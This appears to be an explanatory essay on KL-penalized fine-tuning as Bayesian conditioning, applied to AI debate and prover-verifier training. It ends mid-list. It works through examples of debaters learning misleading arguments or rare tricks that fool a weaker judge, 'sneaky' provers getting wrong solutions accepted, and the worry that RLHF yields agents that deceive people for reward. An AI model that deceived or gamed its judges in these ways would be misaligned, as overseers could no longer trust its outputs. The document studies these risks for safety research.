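# KL-regularized fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning in debate and prover training

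## What do debate and prover training start from, and what is KL divergence?

Debate and prover-verifier training are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. In both, developers have an existing language model argue or write solutions for a weaker judge, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever persuades the judge. Many of these training runs also penalize the model for drifting from the original, with drift usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best achievable result under this penalty is the original model with its outputs reweighted by reward. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

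### Language models as distributions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, and researchers call a model seen this way a *policy*. A policy's habits are the frequencies with which it produces different texts. For example, when asked to review a proof, it might open with "the proof is correct" in 70 samples out of 100 and with "step 3 fails" in 20.

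A reinforcement learning step samples texts from the policy, scores each one with a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring texts less probable. Because training only scores texts the policy produces, a behaviour that appears once in a million samples may never be rewarded. Maximizing reward alone also doesn't preserve variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that average reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Milder versions of this collapse, with less fluent and more repetitive output, have appeared in tasks from translation to code generation. Preventing this collapse is a large part of the reason for penalizing drift from the starting model.

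### Two games for supervising a stronger model

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent maximizes its own chance of winning. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

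In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, which ends at a point simple enough to settle, rather than a full list of every destination's merits.

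Current experiments usually use a narrower game than the 2018 one. In the version from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem and Bob writes a critique of it. One model plays both parts under different prompts. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, judges the exchange eight times, and if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Bob therefore gains whenever Alice loses votes, even if her answer is right. In the 2018 game, by contrast, an agent who agrees with the opponent's answer can give the same one.

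*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game. A verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while a more powerful prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. In one task, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send coordinates, and the verifier learns to look there. If there is no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

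A good verifier is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince it that the answer is "yes" when that is true, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it of "yes" when the true answer is "no".

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one language model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and another, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prover is sometimes "sneaky", meaning it tries to get a wrong solution accepted. A verifier is sound in this paper if no sneaky prover *from the same family of models* can fool it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use a much stricter definition, in which the verifier must reject every incorrect solution anyone could write. A verifier could meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second, because it might have thousands of exploitable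 errors that no prover trained from a given model would ever find.

### What a claim about equilibrium covers

Theory about these games concerns *Nash equilibria*, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They based this hope on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

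"AI Safety via Debate" proves that if both players have unlimited computing power and play optimally, debate lets a judge who can only do quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In its example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a trillion. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After about forty rounds, they are down to a single number, which the judge can test. A false total always loses if Bob plays well, so Alice's best opening is the true count.

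Everything there depends on Bob. He has to know which half is wrong, and he has to say so.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) turns this into two requirements. The first is honesty, which means that when both debaters play their best responses, no dishonest answer would earn more than an honest one. People also describe this as the honest strategy winning at equilibrium. The second is efficiency, which means that the same holds for debaters with realistic computing limits. Ordinary debate has trouble with efficiency because of *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. The proposed remedy is prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability.

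Reaching an equilibrium also does not guarantee a good outcome. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differed in who commits to a strategy first and when the problem appears. If the prover commits first, its best move is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If both players choose at once, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits first, before the problem appears.

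### Where training begins

These results don't describe the model at the start of training. That model already has ways of arguing, and training has to get from there to best play. Irving and colleagues listed this as a separate hope, that self-play would find approximate equilibria and stay near them. They worried about agents that learn honesty, forget how to answer dishonesty, and then start losing to it. Buhl and colleagues list reaching best play as the first of four claims that a developer would have to defend, and they don't think anyone yet knows how to show that a model has left no highly rewarded strategy untried.

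If Bob habitually agrees with people, Alice's lie in the prime-counting debate goes unchallenged. This is a realistic worry about early training. In the Google DeepMind runs, Bob often conceded at first but rarely by the end. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator from a model with only about a billion parameters and concluded that equilibrium incentives do not reliably translate into something gradient-based training can learn. The model's small size may partly explain the failure, though they argue that scale isn't the whole explanation.

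Writers often call the model that training starts from the "pretrained prior". Strictly, a pretrained model has only learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and Buhl and colleagues give such a model as their example of a starting point. Most experiments start from a model that has had further training. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Guan and Hou started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which its developers had tuned to follow instructions. Kim and Lee built their provers from a chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and used a raw pretrained model only for the verifier. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference point for the KL penalty is most often an instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

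The accurate term is therefore *starting model*. Its habits come partly from internet text and partly from later training by its developers. The prompt also matters, because the relevant distribution is the model's distribution after it reads its instructions. Some of the Google DeepMind prompts told Bob to confirm correct solutions, so his early concessions could come from the prompt as easily as from the weights.

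### KL divergence

Write $\pi$ for the fine-tuned policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the fine-tuned policy and its probability under the starting model, taken over everything the fine-tuned policy produces. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

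Suppose a critic can do only two things, concede or attack. The starting model attacks 1% of the time, and after training the critic attacks 50% of the time. An attack is now 50 times as probable as before, and ln 50 is 3.91. A concession is about half as probable as before, which gives −0.68. Each happens half the time, so the divergence is the average of the two, 1.61 nats. Running the change backwards gives a different number:

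| Starting model attacks | Fine-tuned policy attacks | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.69 |

Adopting the rare behaviour produces a KL divergence that grows without limit as the starting model's probability of that behaviour approaches zero. If the probability is exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. Abandoning a behaviour that the starting model shows half the time produces a divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the average runs over the texts the fine-tuned policy produces, and texts it no longer produces contribute nothing.

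Dropping a habit requires little KL divergence only if the starting model often did something else. Dropping something it did 90% of the time requires 2.3 nats, and dropping something it did 99% of the time requires 4.6 nats, the same as always doing something it used to do 1% of the time.

Training maximizes the policy's average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so each nat of divergence subtracts β from the objective. At β = 0.1, raising the attack rate from 1% to 50% subtracts 0.16. If the reward is the critic's chance of winning, attacking more has to raise that chance by over 16 percentage points to improve the objective.

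Real critics have more than two options, but the two-option calculation still applies if we sort their texts into two kinds. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives the rule that the total divergence equals the divergence between the shares of each kind plus the average divergence within each kind. If the fine-tuned critic writes its attacks just as the starting model wrote its rare ones, the second part is zero and the total is 1.61 nats. If training also changes how the attacks are written, the total is higher.

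The KL divergence for a whole response equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof, based on the fact that a text's probability is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the same identity and specifies that the expectation is over text sampled from the fine-tuned policy. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so training code usually samples a text, adds up its tokens' log-probabilities under each model, and uses the difference between the two totals as an estimate.

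Small per-token divergences therefore add up. A 500-token critique that drifts from the starting model by an average of 0.01 nats per token ends up 5 nats away. A model would diverge by the same amount if it always opened with a verdict that the starting model gave about once in 150 tries, then continued exactly as the starting model would have. In that case, all of the divergence comes from the first few words.

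## Why is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty compared to Bayesian conditioning?

Korbak and colleagues showed that the best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model reweighted by reward. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### The best policy under a penalty

Let r(x) be the reward for a text x, and let β be the penalty coefficient. Training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

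where the first term is the average reward over texts the policy produces. Now build a new distribution. Take the starting model's probability for each text, multiply it by exp(r(x)/β), and divide by whatever total makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the *target distribution*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of it:

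$$r(x) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

Substitute this for r(x) in the objective. The average reward turns into an average of ln(π\*/π₀), the penalty is an average of ln(π/π₀), and π₀ cancels when we subtract one from the other. What remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy, and the remaining KL term is zero only at π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy. The penalty measures divergence from the starting model, and maximizing reward minus that penalty is the same as minimizing a second divergence, from the target distribution.

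The formula is easier to use as a statement about odds. For any two texts a and b,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Because Z cancels, only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the target. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A text with zero probability under the starting model also has zero probability under the target, whatever its reward.

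Sometimes developers set a hard limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty. The optimum still comes from the same family of reweighted distributions, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) describes it as the one with β set so that the divergence equals the limit.

### Prior, likelihood and evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal their odds before it times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The odds formula above has the same form, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

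Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no "optimality" variable and treat "yes" as the evidence, with probability exp(r(x)) for a text x. This is a valid probability only if rewards are never positive, which is easy to arrange by subtracting the maximum reward from all of them. At β = 1, the target distribution is then the starting model's distribution over texts, conditioned on "yes".

For some rewards, the comparison is exact. If a debater's reward r is the logarithm of the probability that the judge votes for its speech, and β is 1, then exp(r) is that probability, and the target distribution is the starting model's distribution over speeches, conditioned on winning. At β = 0.1, the likelihood is the probability of winning raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges all had to vote for the speech.

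The comparison also applies to a pass/fail reward. Suppose a verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and always reaches the same verdict on the same solution. If 1% of the starting model's solutions pass, then 2.7% of the target distribution's solutions pass at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2, and 99.6% at β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, the failing solutions disappear and the passing ones keep their relative probabilities, so a passing proof that the starting model wrote twice as often as another is still twice as common. This limit is exactly the starting model's distribution conditioned on passing. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every failure would produce the same distribution without training.

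With a graded reward, such as a judge's confidence score between 0 and 1 for each speech, the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring speech as β goes to zero, which is the collapse Korbak and colleagues warned about. A very small β therefore gives either clean conditioning or collapse, depending on how many texts tie for the highest reward. It gives conditioning when a prover is rewarded for an accept/reject verdict, and collapse when the prover is rewarded for how convincing the verifier finds its solution.

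Most debate rewards are a win probability or a share of the votes, and for those exp(r/β) isn't the probability of any event. Calling the result "conditioning" is then an analogy, though the formula is still exact. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking a human how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Failing that, it suggests at least keeping the reward bounded, which limits how far training can move the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the odds between two texts can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

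### A debater that misleads one time in a hundred

Suppose a starting model, asked to defend an answer, gives a misleading argument 1 time in 100 and an honest one 99 times in 100. Suppose also that the judge is slightly too easy to fool, so misleading arguments earn 0.1 more reward than honest ones. The odds formula gives the share of misleading arguments in the target distribution:

| β | Factor on the odds of misleading | Misleading share | KL divergence from the starting model (nats) |
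|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The judge's error is the same in every row, but the debater is honest 93% of the time at β = 0.05, half the time at about β = 0.022, and almost never at β = 0.01. Because the reward difference is divided by β in an exponent, a developer who lowers β from 0.05 to 0.01 to speed up learning gets a debater that is almost always dishonest instead of one that is usually honest.

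The calculation doesn't depend on whether an argument is true. If honest arguments had the 0.1 advantage, the share of misleading arguments at β = 0.05 would fall from 1% to about 0.14%. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie amounts to a claim that honest arguments have an advantage.

The example assumes that every misleading argument earns the same reward. In practice rewards vary, which makes the problem worse. A group's share of the target distribution depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the group, and that average depends mostly on the group's highest rewards. Suppose every honest argument earns 0.6, while 90% of misleading arguments are clumsy and earn 0.4, and the other 10% are slick and earn 0.8. Misleading arguments then earn 0.44 on average, well below the honest arguments' 0.6. Their share still rises from 1% to about 5% at β = 0.05, and to about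 96% at β = 0.02, nearly all of it slick. A developer who compared only the average rewards of honest and misleading arguments in the starting model would wrongly conclude that training favors honest ones.

### From melodies to language models

The idea of treating a trained network as a prior is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a neural network trained to write melodies by predicting the next note, but its melodies wandered. They used rules of music theory as a reward. Because they didn't trust the rules to capture what makes a melody good, they also penalized KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. People rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The same method, applied to a network that wrote molecules as strings of characters, raised the share of strings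 that described a valid molecule.

They also tried simply adding the frozen network's log-probability to the reward. The best policy then always picks the top-scoring action. The KL penalty has an extra term, −ln π(x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions, so the optimal policy stays random.

Jaques and colleagues took their method from *KL control*, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximizes reward while staying near a prior policy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, described the general framework, called *control as inference*. In this framework, each step an agent takes has a yes-or-no variable for whether that step was optimal, and the probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward. Choosing actions then means inferring what the agent probably did, given that every step was optimal.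 Courses of action with more total reward are exponentially more probable.

According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the KL penalty was used in 2017 to preserve what a model had learned in pretraining, and in 2019 with rewards learned from human preferences. It then became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2022 many laboratories used a KL penalty, and Korbak and colleagues complained that few people understood why it was there.

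### Is reinforcement learning the wrong description?

Korbak and colleagues conclude from their result that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, and that the KL divergence explains why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds. They argue that maximizing reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. Their example of such a method is generative distributional control, which defines a target distribution and trains the model toward it using a divergence that no reward function reproduces.

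Korbak and colleagues' objection to collapse assumes that variety is worth keeping, which isn't always true. Someone who asks for the sum of two numbers wants the right sum every time. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this for tasks like translation, but they answer that a full distribution over answers can be used to measure the model's confidence, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor anyway. Another objection to their view is that developers who want ten different answers should reward difference directly, since there is no particular reason why staying near internet text would supply the right kind of variety.

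I think the reward's flaws justify the prior in debate better than variety does. The judge is weaker than the debaters, so we know in advance that the reward is partly wrong. The starting model is then a second source of information about acceptable behaviour, and a Bayesian would want to use it along with the reward. If the reward were perfect, any pull toward the starting model would only get in the way.

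Their more durable contribution is to separate two steps: choosing a target distribution and finding a way to sample from it. Either step can fail on its own, since the reward may not capture what people want and training may never get near the target. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, takes this further and treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution. In one chapter, he conditioned models during pretraining by training them to imitate internet text together with scores for how well it fits human preferences. This worked better than the other pretraining objectives he tried, and using feedback from the start was often more effective than saving it for fine-tuning.

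It is possible to sample from the target distribution π\* without training the model. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) do this for agents built on models that are available only through an API and so can't be retrained. They run many copies of an agent in parallel, and a small separate model estimates how much reward each unfinished run will still earn. At intervals they drop weak runs and duplicate strong ones. As the number of copies grows, the surviving runs approach samples from π\*. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, this method beat prompting, and with enough copies it also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning. However, the experiments kept only the best run, which goes beyond sampling from the target.

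Korbak and colleagues also noted that their picture did not explain a result from earlier RLHF experiments, in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Part of this does follow from the formula. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by exp(r/β) raises the mean by σ²/β, leaves the standard deviation unchanged, and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives a reward gain of σ√(2·KL), so the target distributions for different values of β lie on a square-root curve. The experiments, however, tracked single runs over the course of training, and an unfinished run need not match the target distribution for any β.

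### Does training reach the target?

Training minimizes KL(π‖π\*), called *reverse KL*, which averages over texts that the policy produces. *Forward KL*, KL(π\*‖π), averages over texts that the target produces. Both are zero when the policy matches the target, but they penalize mismatches very differently.

Suppose the target distribution splits its probability equally between two good ways of attacking a flawed proof, and the trained critic learns only one of them. The reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the critic's objective is 0.69β below its maximum. At β = 0.01 that is 0.007, which is easy to miss in noisy training. The forward KL would be infinite. In general, dropping a set of texts that holds a share q of the target lowers the objective by only −β ln(1 − q). The exact optimum keeps both attacks, but if a run loses one, recovering it raises the objective only slightly.

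Forward KL would discourage this, but it is hard to compute. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that calculating it directly requires summing over every possible response. Averaging over the policy's own samples is possible in principle, but each sample then needs a weight of π\*(x)/π(x), which requires an estimate of Z.

Hubinger and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why RLHF models often give narrower answers than pretrained ones. Pretraining minimizes a forward KL, which penalizes a model for failing to cover things people write, while RLHF in effect minimizes a reverse KL, which penalizes it for writing things people would not. The direction of the KL may matter less than this suggests, though. *A Comedy of Estimators* cites later work that found coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the starting model's probabilities.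 This is consistent with the formula, where a small β concentrates the target itself.

The direction of the penalty toward the starting model is a separate choice, and training code can implement it incorrectly. The two main algorithms also apply the penalty at different points. According to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtracts the penalty from the reward before estimating how good each token was, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adds a KL term at the end of its objective. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found that several common ways of writing the loss do not give the intended gradient, even on average, and that one of them penalizes the divergence in the opposite direction.

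That mistake would make the penalty β times KL(π₀‖π), and the optimum would no longer be an exponential reweighting. Setting the derivative to zero gives π(x) = βπ₀(x)/(λ − r(x)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the debater example, the misleading share would be about 51% at β = 0.05, compared with 7% under the intended penalty, and 90% at β = 0.01, compared with 99.6%. The reversed penalty mostly penalizes a policy for abandoning things the starting model did, and does little to prevent it from doing things the starting model rarely did.

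Reverse KL to the starting model penalizes tokens that model almost never produces so steeply that training can hardly explore them, according to *CARE-RFT* (2026). In that paper's experiments, the penalty preserved calibration and factual accuracy but gave smaller gains on a mathematics benchmark than training without it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on a small model learning mathematics and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model's output too random.

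Even with a correct loss, a policy can end up far from the target distribution if the highest-reward texts are too rare to be sampled. For example, a trick might appear in one in a million of the starting model's speeches and earn 0.2 more reward than anything else. At β = 0.01, the target distribution multiplies the trick's odds by about 485 million, so 99.8% of its speeches use the trick. But a run that samples 100,000 speeches from something close to the starting model has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The target distribution describes what an ideal optimizer would reach, so a policy from a short run may look much safer than the target. Longer training, or a prompt that makes the trick more common, could bring the policy closer to the target.

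Developers often stop a run once the model has drifted a certain distance from where it started, with or without an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the formal result covers this kind of early stopping. They expect the practical difference to be small, mainly because earlier experiments on reward models found that an explicit penalty didn't increase true reward at a given KL divergence. They acknowledge that this evidence is about how much reward a policy earns, not how it generalizes, which is what the comparison to conditioning is about.

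### The opponent's turns

When a model writes a single text, the next state is the text so far plus the token it has just written, as Jaques and colleagues noted. In a debate, the opponent and the judge also act, so the debater controls only its own turns.

The algebra above still works if x stands for a whole transcript. P\* is then the distribution of transcripts that the starting model would produce against the real opponent and judge, reweighted by exp(r/β). Maximizing the objective still means minimizing the reverse KL to P\*. But P\* changes the probabilities of the opponent's replies as well as the debater's speeches, and the debater controls only its own speeches, so it cannot match P\*.

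For example, a debater might choose between a careful argument, which always earns a reward of 0.6, and a bluff. The bluff earns 0 when the opponent exposes it, which happens nine times in ten, and 1 when the opponent misses it. The starting model picks each option half the time, and β is 0.1.

- Reweighting whole transcripts gives the careful argument a weight of e⁶, about 403. The bluff gets 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, about 2,203. The bluff therefore appears in 85% of the reweighted transcripts, and in nearly all of those the opponent has missed it.
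- The best policy compares average rewards, 0.6 against 0.1. The odds are e⁵, or 148 to 1, in favour of the careful argument, so it bluffs less than 1% of the time.

A debater that copied the bluffing rate in the reweighted transcripts would earn about 0.18 on average when it could have earned 0.6. More generally, Levine explains that when chance events occur between an agent's actions, exact inference conditions both the actions and the environment on success, so the resulting policy is optimistic and takes bad risks. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also notes that the inference covers the agent's future observations as well as its actions.

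Levine's correction is to hold the environment at its true probabilities and let only the policy change. For a debater, with s as the transcript so far, a as its next speech and s′ as the transcript after the others reply, this gives

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \beta\ln\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

V at the end of the debate is the final reward, and its earlier values are calculated backwards from there. The policy at each turn is still a prior multiplied by an exponential, so each turn still has the Bayesian form. However, the policy can no longer be described as "what the starting model would have said in the debates it won".

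The equivalence fails even for ordinary win-or-lose rewards. Suppose a debater starts out equally likely to make a careful argument, which wins 60% of debates, or a bluff, which wins 10%. Conditioning on a win gives odds of 6 to 1 for the careful argument. Reweighting transcripts by exp(reward/β) never gives odds above 6 to 1, however small β is. The policy that maximizes KL-penalized reward has odds of 148 to 1 at β = 0.1, and the odds keep rising as β falls. The same difference appears in a single-turn game if the judge's vote is random, because the debater can influence the vote but not choose it.

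Hwang and colleagues include the environment's responses in the prior and resample whole runs, so runs in which the environment happened to respond favorably are more likely to be selected. This does no harm if the environment always responds the same way or if an agent can retry, but a debater facing a live opponent can't retry.

### Which speaker does the reward select?

Hubinger and colleagues ask what kind of system reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of text in the world, which a prompt conditions on a particular passage. Reinforcement learning could condition it on something less specific, such as "some text that satisfies these criteria". Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that an RLHF model still predicts text, but under a condition chosen by the reward. The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that pursues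 reward and may deceive people to get it. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

They describe two ways the comparison to conditioning could fail. A pretrained model needs planning machinery to predict people who plan, and training could use that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Or the condition might be so complicated that training more easily finds a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. They see a KL penalty as one protection against the first failure, because a model that must stay near its starting distribution has to keep its general ability to predict. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the run could serve the same purpose.

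Even if the hypothesis is true, it can be unclear which condition the model has learned. A reward for images with a cat in them conditions on there being a cat. The condition is less clear with a reward for helpfulness. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could both earn it.

For a debater, the two candidates might be someone who believes the answer and an advocate paid to defend it. Suppose that nine in ten of the starting model's speeches read like the believer's and one in ten like the advocate's. If both kinds earn the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1 after training, at any β. If the advocate's speeches earn 0.1 more, their share rises to 45% at β = 0.05. Advocates are told which side to defend, so a prompt that assigns the model a side probably makes the advocate more likely before training begins.

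If the believer and the advocate wrote identical speeches, no reward for speeches could separate them. But if each were asked in private whether the answer is correct, the believer would say yes, while the advocate might say that it was assigned that side. The derivation doesn't determine which reply the trained model would give, because it fixes the best distribution only for the prompts used in training. Behaviour on other prompts depends on how the change in the weights generalizes, so two models with the same score and the same KL divergence on every training debate could answer the private question differently.

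## Which strategies can a debater or prover reach within a limited KL budget?

Training can give a debater a new strategy only if the extra reward outweighs the KL penalty and the strategy appears in enough samples to be reinforced. The KL divergence can be calculated, but how often the strategy appears depends on the training run, and the evidence about that is more mixed.

### The price of a rare strategy

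A *KL budget* is an upper limit on how many nats a policy may move from the starting model over a whole transcript. Take any set of outputs, such as all the speeches that use a certain trick. Suppose the starting model produces one of them with probability p and the fine-tuned policy does so with probability q. Changes in how the outputs are written can only add to the divergence between these shares, so

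$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If p is 0.001, always using the trick costs at least 6.9 nats and using it half the time costs at least 2.8. The formula also works in reverse, giving the largest share that a fixed budget allows:

| Starting probability | Nats to use it half the time | Nats to use it always | Largest share for 1 nat | Largest share for 3 nats | Largest share for 10 nats |
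|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 36% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 22% | 53% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 13.8 | 10% | 26% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 20.7 | 6% | 17% | 52% |

The KL needed to always use a strategy grows with the logarithm of its rarity under the prior, so a strategy a thousand times rarer needs only 6.9 more nats. Occasional use needs less. With 3 nats, a debater could use a one-in-a-billion strategy in a sixth of its debates. A small budget therefore limits how often a debater can use a rare strategy, but doesn't prevent its use.

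Budgets are also usually averages. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the theory treats each prompt separately, but developers optimize over a whole set of prompts. An average budget of 1 nat could allow 10 nats on one question in ten if the policy stays the same on the other nine. With 10 nats, a debater could always use a strategy that it used about once in 22,000 attempts before fine-tuning, on the questions where that strategy helps most.

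With a penalty in place of a fixed budget, the reward decides how much divergence is worthwhile. From the odds formula, a strategy with starting probability p reaches half of the target distribution when it earns more than the alternatives by

$$\Delta r = \beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At β = 0.05, a one-in-a-thousand strategy needs a margin of 0.35 to make up half of the target. If the reward is the chance of winning, the strategy has to raise a debater's win rate from 50% to 85%, which is a large gain for one strategy. At β = 0.01, a margin of 0.07 is enough. The change is also abrupt, because a strategy goes from 10% of the target to 90% when its margin grows by 4.4β, or 0.22 at β = 0.05.

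If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward margin is at most 1. At β = 0.1, a strategy with prior probability below about 1 in 22,000 therefore cannot make up half of the target distribution. The limit is about 1 in 500 million at β = 0.05, and at β = 0.01 it is too small to exclude any strategy of practical interest.

### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Some methods diverge from the starting model by a known amount without any training. *Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the starting model's outputs are ranked by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the highest of n random ranks has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n nats, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 3.2 nats for n = 64.

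Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The true divergence can be much lower. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the judge prefers one of them, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The bound is close to exact when no single output is likely enough to come up twice among the n samples. This is usually true of a debate speech a few hundred words long, but not of a one-word verdict.

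The highest-scoring of n samples beats a fresh sample from the starting model at most n/(n+1) of the time, as measured by the score used for selection. For n = 10, that limit is 91%, and the KL divergence is 1.4 nats. Selection can therefore get most of what it can gain from ordinary variation between speeches within a small KL budget.

A *quantilizer* samples from the top-scoring fraction f of the starting model's outputs. Every output in that fraction becomes 1/f times as probable, so the divergence is exactly ln(1/f), which is 2.3 nats for the top tenth and 4.6 for the top hundredth. Best-of-10 has about the same divergence as a quantilizer over the top quarter.

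Equal divergence doesn't mean equal protection against rare tricks, though. Suppose a trick appears in one speech in a thousand and the judge scores it above everything else. Here is how often it appears at 3.2 nats:

- A quantilizer (over the top 4%) uses it in about 2% of speeches, because no output becomes more than 24 times as probable.
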